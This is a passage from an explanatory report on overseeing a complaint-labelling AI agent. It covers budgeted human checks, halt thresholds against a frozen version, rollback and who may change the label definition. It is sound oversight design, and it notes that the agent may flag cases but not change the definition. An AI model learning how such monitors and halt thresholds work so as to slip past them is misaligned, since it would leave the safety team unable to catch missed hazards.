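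The new definition needs a version number, a date and a written reason. On that date, the company should switch the agent, its notes, the checker and the reviewers to it together. Otherwise, the checker will report correct labels as errors. Staff have to relabel the affected cases in the reference set and the training data, keeping the old labels in a separate field. If old labels stay in a growing training pool, the agent will keep shifting back toward the old definition for many rounds. Once the agent passes its tests, the company should save a new frozen version of it, because the old version's labels will now differ from the agent's for legitimate reasons.

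### A plan for 100 judgements a month

The hypothetical company receives about 4,000 complaints every four weeks and can pay for 100 extra human judgements in that time. The earlier procedure was based on 200 a week, or 800 every four weeks. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a company using the plan should adjust them to its own error rates and the harm a missed complaint could cause.

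Staff already read every complaint that the agent labels "safety", so they notice false alarms in their normal work. Most of the budget can therefore go to complaints that the agent labels "other" and to checks on the reviewers. Reviewers see all 100 cases in random order, without the agent's labels.

| Cases | Judgements | Halt if |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints on which the current and frozen versions disagree | 30 | The frozen version is right about 20 or more, and the versions disagree on over 1% of all complaints |
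| Random complaints labelled "other" | 30 | Staff mark two or more "safety" |
| Old complaints with agreed labels | 20 | Reviewers change four or more labels |
| Earlier complaints about faults that have since injured someone | 10 | The agent labelled any real warning "other" |
| Second opinions on doubtful cases and new reference cases | 10 | No halt |

Disagreements between the versions should get a large share of the budget because they often reveal errors. In the week 12 situation, the versions would disagree on about 120 of 4,000 complaints, and nearly all of the 30 that staff read would be errors by the current version. A random sample of 30 complaints from the "other" pile would have only a 61% chance of including a missed hazard. Random samples are still necessary because they can reveal hazards that both versions miss. A single missed hazard is not enough for a halt, but staff should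 search the archive for similar complaints.

Each month the agent also labels the 120 cases in the chain test's reference set, which takes no new human judgements. The company halts the loop if the agent gets six or more wrong in any of the three hazard groups of 20. If the agent normally gets 90% right, each group would fail by chance about 1% of the time. If its accuracy in a group falls to 60%, this check will catch the drop 87% of the time. Xie and Hu propose rolling a system back when measures such as the variety of its output fall. The company can watch those measures too, but it shouldn't rely on them, as the earlier example of swapped hazards showed.

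Leaving injuries aside, these rules would cause a false halt a little more than once a year. That is acceptable only if a halt causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. During a halt, the agent keeps sorting complaints, but it can't update its notes, and nobody retrains it. The company restores the model, prompt, notes, retrieved documents and cut-off from the last version that passed every check, because restoring only the notes could leave the cause in place. It also removes labels assigned since that version from the training data and uses the restored version to relabel the affected complaints. Until staff find the cause, a complaint goes to the safety team if either the restored version or the one it replaced labels it "safety".

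If the old complaints caused the halt, the reviewers may be at fault rather than the agent. The company should stop using new human labels for training until the reviewers have discussed the cases whose labels they changed. They may have become careless or noticed a real problem with the definition.

Anyone on the safety or engineering team may halt the loop. An engineer may restore an earlier version but may not change the definition or the reference labels. Only the head of product safety may change those, with the agreement of a second person who doesn't work on the agent or in sales. They need a written proposal and at least 50 complaints that staff have labelled under both the current and proposed definitions, which uses up one month's budget. Reviewers can propose changes, and the agent can flag cases that don't fit, but neither can make the changes.
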